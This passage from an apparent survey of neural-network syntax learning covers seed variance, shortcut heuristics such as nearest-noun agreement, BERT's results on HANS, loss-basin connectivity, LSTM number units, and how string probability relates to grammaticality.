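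In their experiments, one recurrent network (the encoder) reads a statement and passes its final hidden state to another (the decoder), which writes out a sentence. A marker at the end of the statement indicates whether the decoder should repeat it or turn it into a question. The 120,000 training examples included statements with a relative clause after the subject, but the decoder only had to repeat those. The researchers used simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention, which gives the decoder a weighted sum of all the encoder's hidden states at every step. They trained all six designs on two small versions of English with 100 seeds per version, or 1,200 networks in total.

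Five of the six designs got more than 94% of their outputs exactly right on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. Even the best design got only about 13% exactly right on the questions that separate the rules. The researchers therefore scored only the first word, which shows the auxiliary the network moved. Only the GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main verb's auxiliary. GRUs without attention and most LSTMs produced the first auxiliary nearly every time. Copies of the same design often gave very different results. Most LSTMs with attention did badly, but one got nearly every first word right.

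A correct first word is weak evidence that a network has learned the whole rule. The GRUs with attention put the main verb's auxiliary at the front in 48% of their outputs, but also deleted it from its old position in only 3% of outputs. In another 21% they deleted nothing, a common mistake among children. In the other 24% they deleted the auxiliary in the relative clause, a mistake the researchers say children have not been observed to make.

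The test also can't exclude a rule that ignores most of the structure. In these languages, relative clauses never contain other relative clauses, so the main verb's auxiliary is always the second one in the separating sentences. A network could find it by skipping one auxiliary whenever "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary. Only sentences with deeper nesting would reveal this shortcut.

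### What makes the structural rule more likely

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, repeated the experiment with two kinds of attention. Location-based attention weights the encoder's states using only the decoder, while content-based attention also uses the encoder's states. The table gives the median percentage, over 100 seeds, of separating questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary.

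| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | did not learn the task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Adding location-based attention made the GRU favour the structural rule, but adding content-based attention mostly did not. In simple recurrent networks, content-based attention scored higher than location-based attention. The researchers had no general explanation for this.

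The medians also don't show how much results varied between seeds. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention had a median of 64%, but individual copies ranged from 17% to 90%. A median can exaggerate a difference between designs. If every copy scores either 0% or 100%, the median jumps from 0% to 100% when the share of successful copies rises from 49% to 51%.

McCoy and colleagues found a partial explanation for the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. An LSTM's ability to count helps it with aⁿbⁿ, but it also lets the network easily keep track of word positions, which may make the first-auxiliary rule, the wrong one here, easier to learn. When McCoy and colleagues changed the LSTM's cell update to a weighted average like the GRU's, its median with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the weighted average from the GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%.

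A network that favours the structural rule for questions may not favour structural rules in other tasks. In another task, the networks changed sentences from past to present tense. For "The newt near the walruses slept", the correct verb is "sleeps", which agrees with the subject, but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "sleep". The training data again fitted both rules. All the recurrent designs that learned this task followed the nearest noun, and their medians for the correct rule were between 0% and 4%.

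Only networks that combined words in the order of the correct parse tree favoured the structural rule on both tasks, with medians of 99% for questions and 94% for tense. When the same networks used trees that did not match the grammar, the medians fell to 5% and 7%. Ordinary GRUs did not prefer the structural rule even when brackets in the input marked the correct structure.

The ordinary recurrent networks could learn the structural rule. When the training data included questions that separated the two rules, GRUs without attention chose the right auxiliary every time. They learned the first-auxiliary rule equally well when the data supported it. The architecture could therefore represent both rules, and gradient descent could find both. With ambiguous data, the choice between them depended on details of the architecture, the training settings and the seed.

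Less direct evidence in the data can also help. In the 2018 experiment, one language had auxiliaries that agreed with their subjects, as in "the newt does" and "the newts do". All six designs were significantly more likely to choose the main verb's auxiliary in that language. The 2020 experiment also trained GRUs on questions and tense together, with separating examples for only one task. In one version, this raised the tense score from 4% to 99%. But the question data in that version happened to contain sentences whose verb agreed with a distant subject, so the networks may have learned agreement directly from them.

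### Training time, objective and data in transformers

Earlier studies had reported that transformers fail on these tasks. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that those studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly stop when accuracy no longer improves on held-out sentences of the same kind as the training sentences. At that point, the transformers' average accuracy on the separating sentences was below 40% on the question task. When training continued for 300,000 steps, the average rose to nearly 90%. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

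This resembles Pollack's parity network, which fitted its training strings before it acquired the general rule. Some recurrent networks that moved the first auxiliary might also have switched to the structural rule with more training. McCoy and colleagues trained each network for at least 30,000 batches of five examples, which is only one and a half passes through the training set, and stopped once the validation score had failed to improve three times in a row. The medians therefore show what the networks learned under this training procedure, not everything the architectures can learn from the data.

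Murty and colleagues trained transformers at five depths, from two to ten layers, with ten seeds at each depth. At intermediate depths, most seeds eventually scored above 80% on the separating sentences, while very shallow and very deep transformers rarely or never did. They also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each transformer's own. Computation was most tree-like at the depth that generalised best, but even transformers that failed had trees close to the correct syntax. Structure inside a network is therefore not enough to show that its answers follow the structural rule.

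The training objective may matter too. A network trained only to produce questions gets no error signal from the words of the statement, whereas a language model must also predict those words. In a statement like "The newts that the yak does amuse do sleep", predicting "do" requires finding the distant subject, which could also favour the structural rule for questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compares transformers trained with five objectives, including language modelling, classification and filling in missing words. All the models start from random weights, so they cannot have acquired a preference for structure from earlier training on English. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes unstable structural generalisation to the training data.

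### One hundred copies of BERT

In these experiments, the researchers removed the separating sentences on purpose. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether copies of one network also diverge when they learn from ordinary data. They used BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on a large amount of English text, and continued its training on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

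The researchers trained 100 copies, all from the same BERT weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small output layer, which has about 2,300 of the model's roughly 110 million weights. On new pairs from MNLI, all copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also largely agreed on individual examples: of 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 and wrong on the same 526.

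The copies were then tested on HANS, which includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A model using it would treat "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies on pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, and from 5% to 55% on all the pairs designed to defeat this shortcut.

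Even the best copies had not learned how word order affects meaning. HANS has only two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and a copy that always used the shortcut would score 0% on these pairs. The 100 copies therefore differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut. They all started from the same pre-trained weights, which probably made them more alike than copies with entirely random starting weights.

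McCoy and colleagues list earlier experiments in which recurrent networks varied just as much. One group trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on the usual test, but in the most variable case, accuracy on new kinds of sequence ranged from near 0% to over 90%. Another group trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables, and only a small number succeeded on new combinations.

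McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima. Variation in accuracy alone does not establish this. Testing it requires comparing the networks' weights, and two sets of weights can look very different even when they compute the same function.

### Different weights, same function

The hidden units of a simple recurrent network have no fixed order. If P is a table that rearranges the units, we can replace the weights by

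W → PW, b → Pb, U → PUPᵀ, V → VPᵀ

The hidden state becomes Ph instead of h at every step. The output layer undoes the rearrangement, since VPᵀPh = Vh, so the outputs don't change. With tanh units, we can also reverse the sign of any unit. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the outputs stay the same if we change the signs of the unit's constant and of all the weights into and out of the unit. A unit's weight to itself changes sign twice, so it keeps its value.

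A network with N tanh units therefore generally has N! × 2ᴺ equivalent copies. Two units give eight copies, and a similar symmetry of the logistic function explains Bodén and colleagues' eight clusters. Ten units give about 3.7 billion copies, and 128 units give about 10²⁵⁴. Each copy of a minimum is another minimum with the same error, so an error surface can have an enormous number of minima even if the network can learn only one solution.

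These symmetries cannot explain why the copies of BERT differed on HANS, because rearranging a network's units does not change its answers. The copies computed different functions, but it is unclear whether they ended up in separate basins or at different points in one broad basin.

A common way to investigate this is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier, but symmetry can create a barrier even when both networks have the same solution. Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Unit 1 has input and output weights of 1, and unit 2 has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the output. But halfway between the two versions, every weight is 0, so the output is always 0 and the loss is high.

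### Basins that match a shortcut

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied the straight-line test to the same 100 copies of BERT. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, the height of the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

where L is the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. Since a line can also have a bump in just one part, the researchers used the highest barrier on any segment of it as the distance between two models. They then grouped models that were close by this measure.

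The copies formed a group of 88 and a group of 12. On the HANS pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30% and the smaller one 10%. On MNLI, they averaged 84.4% and 83.9%. The grouping used no HANS data, so the difference is good evidence that where a run ended up on the loss surface was related to what it had learned. But 30% is below chance. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of syntax because its members tended to use another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause it contains.

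To check whether symmetry had created the barriers, the researchers searched for a rearrangement of units within each of BERT's attention heads that would bring the models closer together. The search kept the original order in every case. The researchers acknowledge that a better rearrangement may exist, but the difference in accuracy on HANS supports their view that the groups are not just copies of each other.

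The groups are less separate than G and L in the one-dimensional picture of a loss surface. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the loss on ordinary pairs stayed nearly constant. The groups may therefore be parts of one winding valley, and a model could in principle move between them without climbing a barrier. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to keep a model in its group. In a similar experiment with 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, models near the edge of the smaller group sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those further inside moved deeper as training continued.

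The link between groups and generalisation was less clear in the other tasks. For duplicate questions, the two groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on the test for shortcuts, and ordinary validation scores predicted group membership better. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models fell outside the main group, and it generalised better than the rest. The 48 runs apparently had the same starting weights and differed only in data order. Data order alone may therefore be enough to produce a different solution, though one model is too few to say how often this happens.

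Changing how training begins can remove much of the variation. When the researchers trained the output layer before training the whole model, the barriers became much lower and the clear grouping disappeared. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, with no local minima apart from the best solution, so every run starts the main phase from nearly the same place. But accuracy on HANS changed only slightly. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer initial training, did not form clear groups either, and it did much better on the pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails.

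Juneja and colleagues could also separate the models using only the training data, which suggests that researchers might predict how a run will generalise before testing it on new kinds of example. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) pursues this idea with strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also be properly nested. The string `)(` satisfies only the first rule, because it closes a bracket before opening one. Both rules can use the same counter, but the nesting rule must also reject a string if the count ever falls below zero.

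The researchers could identify certain attention heads using ordinary strings. Models with these heads usually applied the nesting rule to strings on which the two rules give different answers. In one version of the experiment, however, switching the heads off did not change the models' answers on such strings. The heads therefore indicated which rule a model had learned, even though the model did not need them to apply it. The researchers suggest that such structures may be left over from earlier in training.

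### How much recurrent networks differ

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the variation between runs in 3,400 recurrent networks. They trained 50 copies per setting on each of four tasks. The tasks were to remember the most recent non-zero input on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a given frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. They trained each network until its error fell below a fixed threshold, so the copies were about equally good at the training task.

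The researchers measured how much the networks varied in behaviour, dynamics and weights. They measured behavioural variation by doubling the length of the trials (or just the delay, in the pulse task) and taking the standard deviation of the networks' errors. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule for how each network's activity changes from one step to the next, then compared these rules after allowing for rotations and reflections. To compare weights, they computed the distance between two networks' recurrent weight tables after rearranging the units to make it as small as possible.

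| Change | Behaviour on longer trials | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | less varied | less varied | more varied |
| More change to the hidden layer during training | more varied | less varied | more varied |
| Larger network | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | less varied | less varied | less varied |

The result for harder tasks fits the idea that fewer solutions can satisfy stricter demands, although the weights became more varied. Part of the distance between weights may again come from symmetry. The networks used tanh units, and the distance measure allowed for reordering units but not for flipping their signs, so two networks that compute the same function could still count as different.

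Widening a network usually also makes its learning lazier, which can make the dynamics more varied. Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate to keep the amount of change in the hidden layer constant, so simply adding units to an ordinary recurrent network may not bring the benefit they found in larger networks.

The networks can vary less without more of them having learned the rule. The standard deviation of their errors would be zero if all 50 failed on longer trials in exactly the same way. This matters especially for the penalties, because an L1 penalty can pull an LSTM away from an exact counter. It might make the copies more alike by leading them all to a similar approximation. Detecting this requires the average error on longer trials as well as the standard deviation.

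When training changed the hidden layer more, the networks' dynamics on ordinary trials became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became more varied and larger on average (second row of the table). Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Similar hidden activity on training data is therefore poor evidence that two networks will generalise in the same way.

Other researchers disagree less than it may seem about how many solutions recurrent networks find. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but that these reduce to a handful of mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures for one task, but most runs had some features in common.

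Repeated runs may still miss solutions that gradient descent rarely finds. To look for them, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another, penalising each new one if its activity could be predicted linearly from that of the earlier ones. The usual networks stored information in fixed points or slowly changing states, while the alternatives kept it in activity that changed throughout the trial. Some alternatives did better under difficult new conditions, so the solution that most seeds find is not necessarily the one that generalises best.

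### How many runs are enough

If a share p of runs finds the rule, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that find the rule | All 5 runs fail | All 10 runs fail | Runs needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Bodén and colleagues report an average success rate of about 20% for aⁿbⁿ. At that rate, a researcher who trains five networks has a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. A small sample can also miss unwanted solutions. The smaller group of BERT models contained 12 of 100 runs, so a researcher who trained only five models would have a 53% chance of seeing none from that group.

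If none of n runs succeeds, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the success rate p. The limit is about 6% for 47 runs and 26% for ten. If a transformer of a given depth fails with all ten seeds, we can conclude that it rarely learns the structural rule under those settings, but not that it never does.

Comparisons between designs need even more runs. Suppose one design succeeds in three of ten runs and another in seven of ten. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test for comparing two proportions. With 30 and 70 successes in 100 runs each, it would almost never occur. The question experiments used 100 seeds per design, which was enough to establish large differences between architectures. In a ten-seed experiment, the order of neighbouring depths is uncertain.

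Reporting only the best run hides the success rate. The one LSTM with attention that chose nearly every auxiliary correctly shows that training can reach such a solution. But one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, so we can't say from this run what LSTMs tend to learn. The best result also depends on the number of runs. If 2% of runs find the rule, the chance that at least one run finds it is 10% with five runs and 87% with 100. A group with more computing power could therefore report a better result for the same network. Dropping the worst runs, as Rohde and Plaut did, also hides how often training fails.

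Even on ordinary accuracy, the best run may score highest mainly by luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), researchers trained BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the highest validation scores were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80%, but the researchers estimated that it would be only 0.21% on an unlimited test set. Real differences between the models therefore made up about 7% of the variance, and the rest came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For a larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24% and 2.08%, so real differences made up about 86% of the variance.

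Choosing runs by validation score therefore helps with some models but hardly at all with others. It is also unreliable for finding a rule when a shortcut fits the validation data equally well. Among the 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI, picking the highest validation score would probably have selected a copy from the larger group, because its average was half a point higher and scores varied little within each group. But no copy in either group scored above 55% on the pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails, so no choice among the 100 runs would have produced a model that handled them reliably.

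## Tests on English sentences

Researchers test networks on English sentences for which a grammatical rule and a simpler regularity predict different answers, and compare the networks' answers with the judgements of native speakers. They cannot compute the best possible score, as they can for aⁿbⁿ, because nobody has a complete grammar of English.

### Sorting textbook sentences

Lawrence, Giles and Fong (2000), in *Natural Language Grammatical Inference with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They were testing whether a network could reproduce speakers' judgements without the innate principles that Chomsky assumed. *Natural Language Grammatical Inference* (Lawrence, Fong and Giles, 1996), an earlier account of the work, gives the details of the data and training. The 552 examples came from an introductory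 textbook on Chomsky's framework, and most were in pairs that differed very slightly, such as "I am eager for John to be here" and the ungrammatical "I am eager John to be here".

With so few sentences, a network would see most words only once or twice. The researchers therefore replaced each word with its grammatical category, using separate classes for, say, verbs that need an object and verbs that cannot have one. One encoding of the first sentence above is

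n4 v2 a2 c n4 v2 adv

and the ungrammatical version is the same string without the c, which stands for "for". Some grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had identical encodings, and the researchers removed these contradictions. That left 373 sentences for training and 100 for testing, with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

The 2000 paper compares four recurrent architectures, which differ in what they feed back. Elman's network feeds back the whole hidden layer, while Williams and Zipser's connects every unit to every other, including the outputs. Narendra and Parthasarathy's network feeds back only the outputs, and in the Frasconi-Gori-Soda network each hidden unit feeds back only to itself. The 1996 comparison left out Narendra and Parthasarathy's network but included several methods without memory.

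The researchers were more interested in networks that read one or two words at a time than in networks that see the whole sentence at once, because a network that reads in steps has to carry information forward in its hidden state. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 1996.

| Model and input | Training sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, long window | 100 | 63 |
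| Elman, long window | 100 | 65 |
| Feedforward network, two words | 55 | 54 |
| Frasconi-Gori-Soda, two words | 56 | 59 |
| Elman, two words | 100 | 74 |
| Williams and Zipser, one word | 92 | 71 |

Classifying each new sentence by the labels of the most similar training sentences was at most 65% accurate. This method would probably do better on ordinary text than on the pairs, because when one sentence of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the most similar training sentence often has the opposite label.

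### Getting the networks to train

With short windows, ordinary gradient descent failed completely at first, and the researchers blamed local minima. Several changes helped. They updated the weights after every sentence instead of after a full pass through the data, because the noise this adds can move a network out of a poor minimum. When the error rose sharply, they restored earlier weights and perturbed them slightly. They also set the output targets to 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. A logistic unit reaches 0.9 at an input of about 2.2 but can never reach 1, so training towards 0 and 1 would make the weights grow without limit.

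The learning rate made a considerable difference too. It followed a schedule of the form

η(t) = η₀ / (1 + t/τ)

which keeps the steps large early in training and shrinks them later. The steps were still too large at the end, so the researchers added another term that reduced them further over the last passes.

Other changes did not help. Replacing the logistic function with tanh made little difference, and a cost function based on relative entropy did worse than squared error. The researchers also tried training the network on simpler sentences first and adding more once it had learned those. This consistently lowered performance, in agreement with Rohde and Plaut's later results on starting small.

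To reduce the dependence on starting weights, Lawrence and colleagues tried 50 random sets and kept the one that did best on the training data. The final Elman network had 20 hidden units and was trained for a million updates, or about 2,700 passes through the training set. In the 2000 paper, they also investigated simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a change that increases the error, but does so less often as it proceeds. They attribute the successful learning, however, to the changes to gradient descent.

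The same kind of network failed under standard training and later fitted every training sentence, so Elman's architecture was not the obstacle. The search for weights also seems to explain why Williams and Zipser's network did worse than Elman's. It can represent at least as much with the same number of units, and the researchers attributed its lower score to a more complicated error surface. Local minima are a plausible cause of the early failures, but so are saddle points, and most of these changes would help with either.

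### What a score of 74% says about rules

Lawrence and colleagues concluded in 1996 that the recurrent networks had learned a grammar. They argued, correctly, that a network cannot classify all the training sentences from a two-word window unless it forms internal states. But a network that memorises its data also needs internal states, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks showed.

The Elman network was large enough to memorise the training set, which contains 373 yes-or-no answers. The network has eight inputs for each of two words, 20 hidden units and two outputs, giving 782 weights and constants. Its test score of 74% is also consistent with classifying 48% of the new sentences correctly and guessing on the rest, since a model that did this with a share q of the sentences classified correctly would score q + (1 − q)/2.

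But the gap between 100% and 74% does not prove memorisation either. The textbook's examples were chosen to cover many constructions, so some constructions probably occurred only in the test sentences. A network could have learned general rules for the constructions it saw and still have had no evidence about the others. Telling these explanations apart would require separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar constructions. The network had at least learned something specific to English, since its accuracy on Japanese control sentences was 53%.

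In the 2000 paper, Lawrence and colleagues also extracted automata from the trained networks. They rightly describe each one as an approximation of what a network had learned. The true automaton is not known, so researchers can compare an extracted one only with the network and with the labelled sentences.

Towsey, Diederich and colleagues, in *Natural Language Learning by Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar gap when networks had to predict the next step in the text of a first-year school reader. An Elman network was right 72% of the time on the training text and 63% on new text. Another design, which adds hidden units during training, eventually learned 99.6% of the training text. Its best score on new text was also 63%, reached with only four hidden units, and further learning improved only its fit to the training text.

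### Agreement with the nearest noun

Later studies tested one rule at a time, most often subject-verb agreement, instead of overall grammaticality. The verb should agree with its subject, but the recurrent networks in McCoy and colleagues' tense task made it agree with the nearest noun. Both rules give the correct verb in "The keys are" and "The keys to the cabinets are", but the nearest-noun rule wrongly gives "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

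A language model is trained only to predict the next word, so it needs no extra training for this test. Researchers give it the words before the verb and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" or to "is". Many tests build their sentences from templates. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) uses one that produces sentences like "The customer that hates the dancer laughs". If each of the two nouns can be singular or plural, they differ in number in half the combinations. The nearest-noun shortcut then scores 50% overall, because it is always right when the nouns match in number and always wrong when they differ. The words after the verb do not affect the result. An earlier version of this test set included sentences that differed only in those words, so it counted the same case more than once.

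In natural text, the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun is right much more than 50% of the time. Suppose the nearest noun has the wrong number for 5% of verbs. A well-calibrated model that uses the shortcut gives the nearest noun's number a probability of 0.95, and its average loss on the choice between singular and plural is 0.29 bits per verb. The true rule would bring this close to zero. If a typical sentence has 20 words with an average loss of 6 bits each, learning the rule lowers the total loss by only about 0.2%. The training signal for the rule is therefore weak unless the training objective focuses on agreement.

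*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) compared two kinds of training objective for LSTMs, using a natural corpus with no marking of sentence structure. In one version, the network read a sentence up to the verb and was trained only to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases overall, but in 17% of cases where four nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb.

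That result rules out the nearest-noun shortcut as a full explanation, because both that shortcut and going by the most common number among the nouns so far would have been wrong every time. But the rise from under 1% to 17% shows that the network had not learned the rule exactly, since the nouns in between make no difference under the rule. The test also does not rule out a different shortcut, such as agreeing with the first noun in the sentence.

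In another version, the network received whole sentences labelled as correct or incorrect, without being told where the error was. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next word, errors on the difficult sentences rose sharply, and they concluded that this objective alone was not enough to learn agreement. Kuncoro and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2018 with the same test. Their LSTMs also learned only by predicting words, but did well on long-distance agreement once they had enough hidden units. The earlier network therefore failed at least partly because it was too small. Size may matter because the training signal for agreement is weak, and a small network gains more by using its few units for things that affect more words.

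Kuncoro and colleagues also found that a network does even better when its architecture follows the structure of the sentence, but that adding information about that structure to the input does not help. McCoy and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments on questions and tense. *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful* (2020) compares ordinary LSTMs with LSTMs that combine words in the order of a correct parse tree, all trained on natural text. The tree-based networks did better at agreement. But further training on a small set of constructed sentences greatly improved the ordinary LSTMs as well, so the data accounted for a good part of the difference. Unlike McCoy and colleagues' tense data, natural text contains sentences in which the rule and the shortcut give different answers, but apparently too few for ordinary LSTMs to learn the rule reliably.

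### Sentences without meaning

A model can sometimes choose the right verb form without using grammar. In "The dogs that the farmer owns bark", for example, it can choose "bark" over "barks" because it has learned that the verb goes with "dogs" much more often than with "farmer".

Gulordava and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed clues from meaning by replacing the meaningful words in sentences with random ones of the same grammatical type. This produced sentences like "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where nothing about ideas suggests that they sleep. They tested LSTM language models in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did somewhat worse on the meaningless sentences than on the originals, so they had relied partly on familiar combinations of words. They still predicted agreement well above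 chance, and in Italian they came fairly close to human performance.

LSTMs can usefully be compared with n-gram models, which are Markov models over words. A five-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the subject is five words before the verb, so it falls outside the model's context. The model can still predict the correct verb if plural verbs happen to be more common in such contexts. Replacing the words at random makes a correct prediction unlikely, because the new combination probably never appeared in the training data. An LSTM that gets such sentences right must be retaining some information about the subject until it reaches the verb.

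### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined how the English model from the previous study keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. They found that over long distances the model relied mostly on two units, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Switching off either unit made the model much worse at the sentences that needed it, whereas switching off any other single unit had little effect. Over short distances, the information was spread over many more units.

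An LSTM's gates allow a single unit to keep track of the subject's number until the verb arrives. In "The boys near the car greet", the input gate opens at "boys" and the cell stores a value for plural. The input gate then closes, so "car" can't overwrite the value, and the forget gate stays near 1, which preserves the value until "greet".

Storing grammatical number in a cell is much easier than counting, because the cell's value can still distinguish singular from plural after much of it has leaked away.

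Opening the gate at "boys" but keeping it closed at "car" is difficult because both words are nouns. The gates need information about the structure of the sentence, which has to come from the rest of the hidden state. Lakretz and colleagues found other units that tracked structure and partly controlled the number units. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activity of one such unit followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb across a variety of constructions. It could therefore signal when the number units should store a value and when they should release it.

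This is better evidence of a rule than an agreement score, because it combines a plausible mechanism with an intervention. A network that relied only on nearby words would not need a unit that stays active from subject to verb. The 2020 study found a similarly small set of specialised units in an LSTM trained on Italian, so the result is not limited to one network. Finding out how often the mechanism appears across seeds would require training many copies of the same network.

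### Nested dependencies

The same mechanism predicts an error on the inner verb in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". The network has to remember that "keys" is plural until it reaches "are", and that "man" is singular until it reaches "holds". If the structural units keep the gates closed until the main verb, "man" cannot enter the long-distance store. The inner verb then depends on the short-distance units, which respond to the plural "cabinets" and make "hold" more likely.

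*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* reports that the network scored below chance when another noun separated the subject of a nested clause from its verb. People also made many mistakes on comparable sentences, but they stayed above chance. In other constructions, their pattern of errors was similar to the network's.

A score below chance means that the network systematically favored the wrong form rather than guessing, as one would expect if it made the inner verb agree with the nearest noun. The same network therefore used something like a rule for the outer dependency and a statistical approximation for the inner one.

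The general rule requires storing whether the subject of each open clause is singular or plural, and using the most recently stored value first. This is a stack, but each item is only one bit, so two clauses require only four combinations. An LSTM can easily represent all four, so the architecture doesn't explain the failure at this depth. The training data are a more likely cause. A second long-distance store reduces training error only on sentences where one clause interrupts another and a misleading noun separates the inner subject from its verb, and such sentences are rare.

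### Probability and grammaticality

Agreement tests assume that the sentence a model gives the higher probability is the one that better fits its grammar. Some linguists reject this assumption because probability and grammaticality are different. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was improbable when he wrote it, yet speakers accept it as grammatical. Katzir has argued that language models do not make this distinction and are therefore unsuitable as models of what speakers know. Fox and Katzir nevertheless accept that probability sometimes tracks grammaticality closely enough to be informative.

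Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it with another. They argue that if probabilities reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that no such threshold exists for language models.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m and either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

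P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

summed over all messages and both values of g. They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of possible errors at each step. The grammatical form of a message then has a probability of about (1 − ε) P(m), and a particular version with one error has about ε(1 − ε) P(m)/K. Dividing one by the other gives K/ε. The message has cancelled out, so the grammatical version is always more probable by the same factor.

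With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, that factor is 1,000:

| Message | Probability of the message | Grammatical form | Form with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| rare | 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

In each row, the grammatical form is more probable than the erroneous one. But the erroneous form of the common message is 1,000 times as probable as the grammatical form of the rare one, so no probability threshold could separate grammatical from erroneous forms, even for a model that reproduced these probabilities perfectly. The table also shows why the two probabilities in a pair should rise and fall together from one pair to the next.

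The third prediction is that, within a well-matched pair, the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences will correlate with the difference between the log-probabilities, since both depend mainly on the error. Hu and colleagues tested all three predictions on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese and found support for each.

This is a good answer to the threshold argument, and it also explains a contrast in the earlier experiments. In aⁿbⁿ or an artificial grammar, the training data contain no errors, so ε is zero and an ideal predictor gives every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. Marcus could therefore fairly criticise Rohde and Plaut's networks for failing to separate rare words from impossible ones. Real text contains errors, so a model of it should give some ungrammatical strings a probability above zero.

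The framework still has a problem with agreement tests, because an agreement error can come from the wrong noun or the wrong verb. "The moon emerge" is one change away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", and Hu and colleagues count it as forming a minimal pair with each. But their definition requires that the ungrammatical string almost certainly has the same message as its partner, and this cannot be true for both pairs. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

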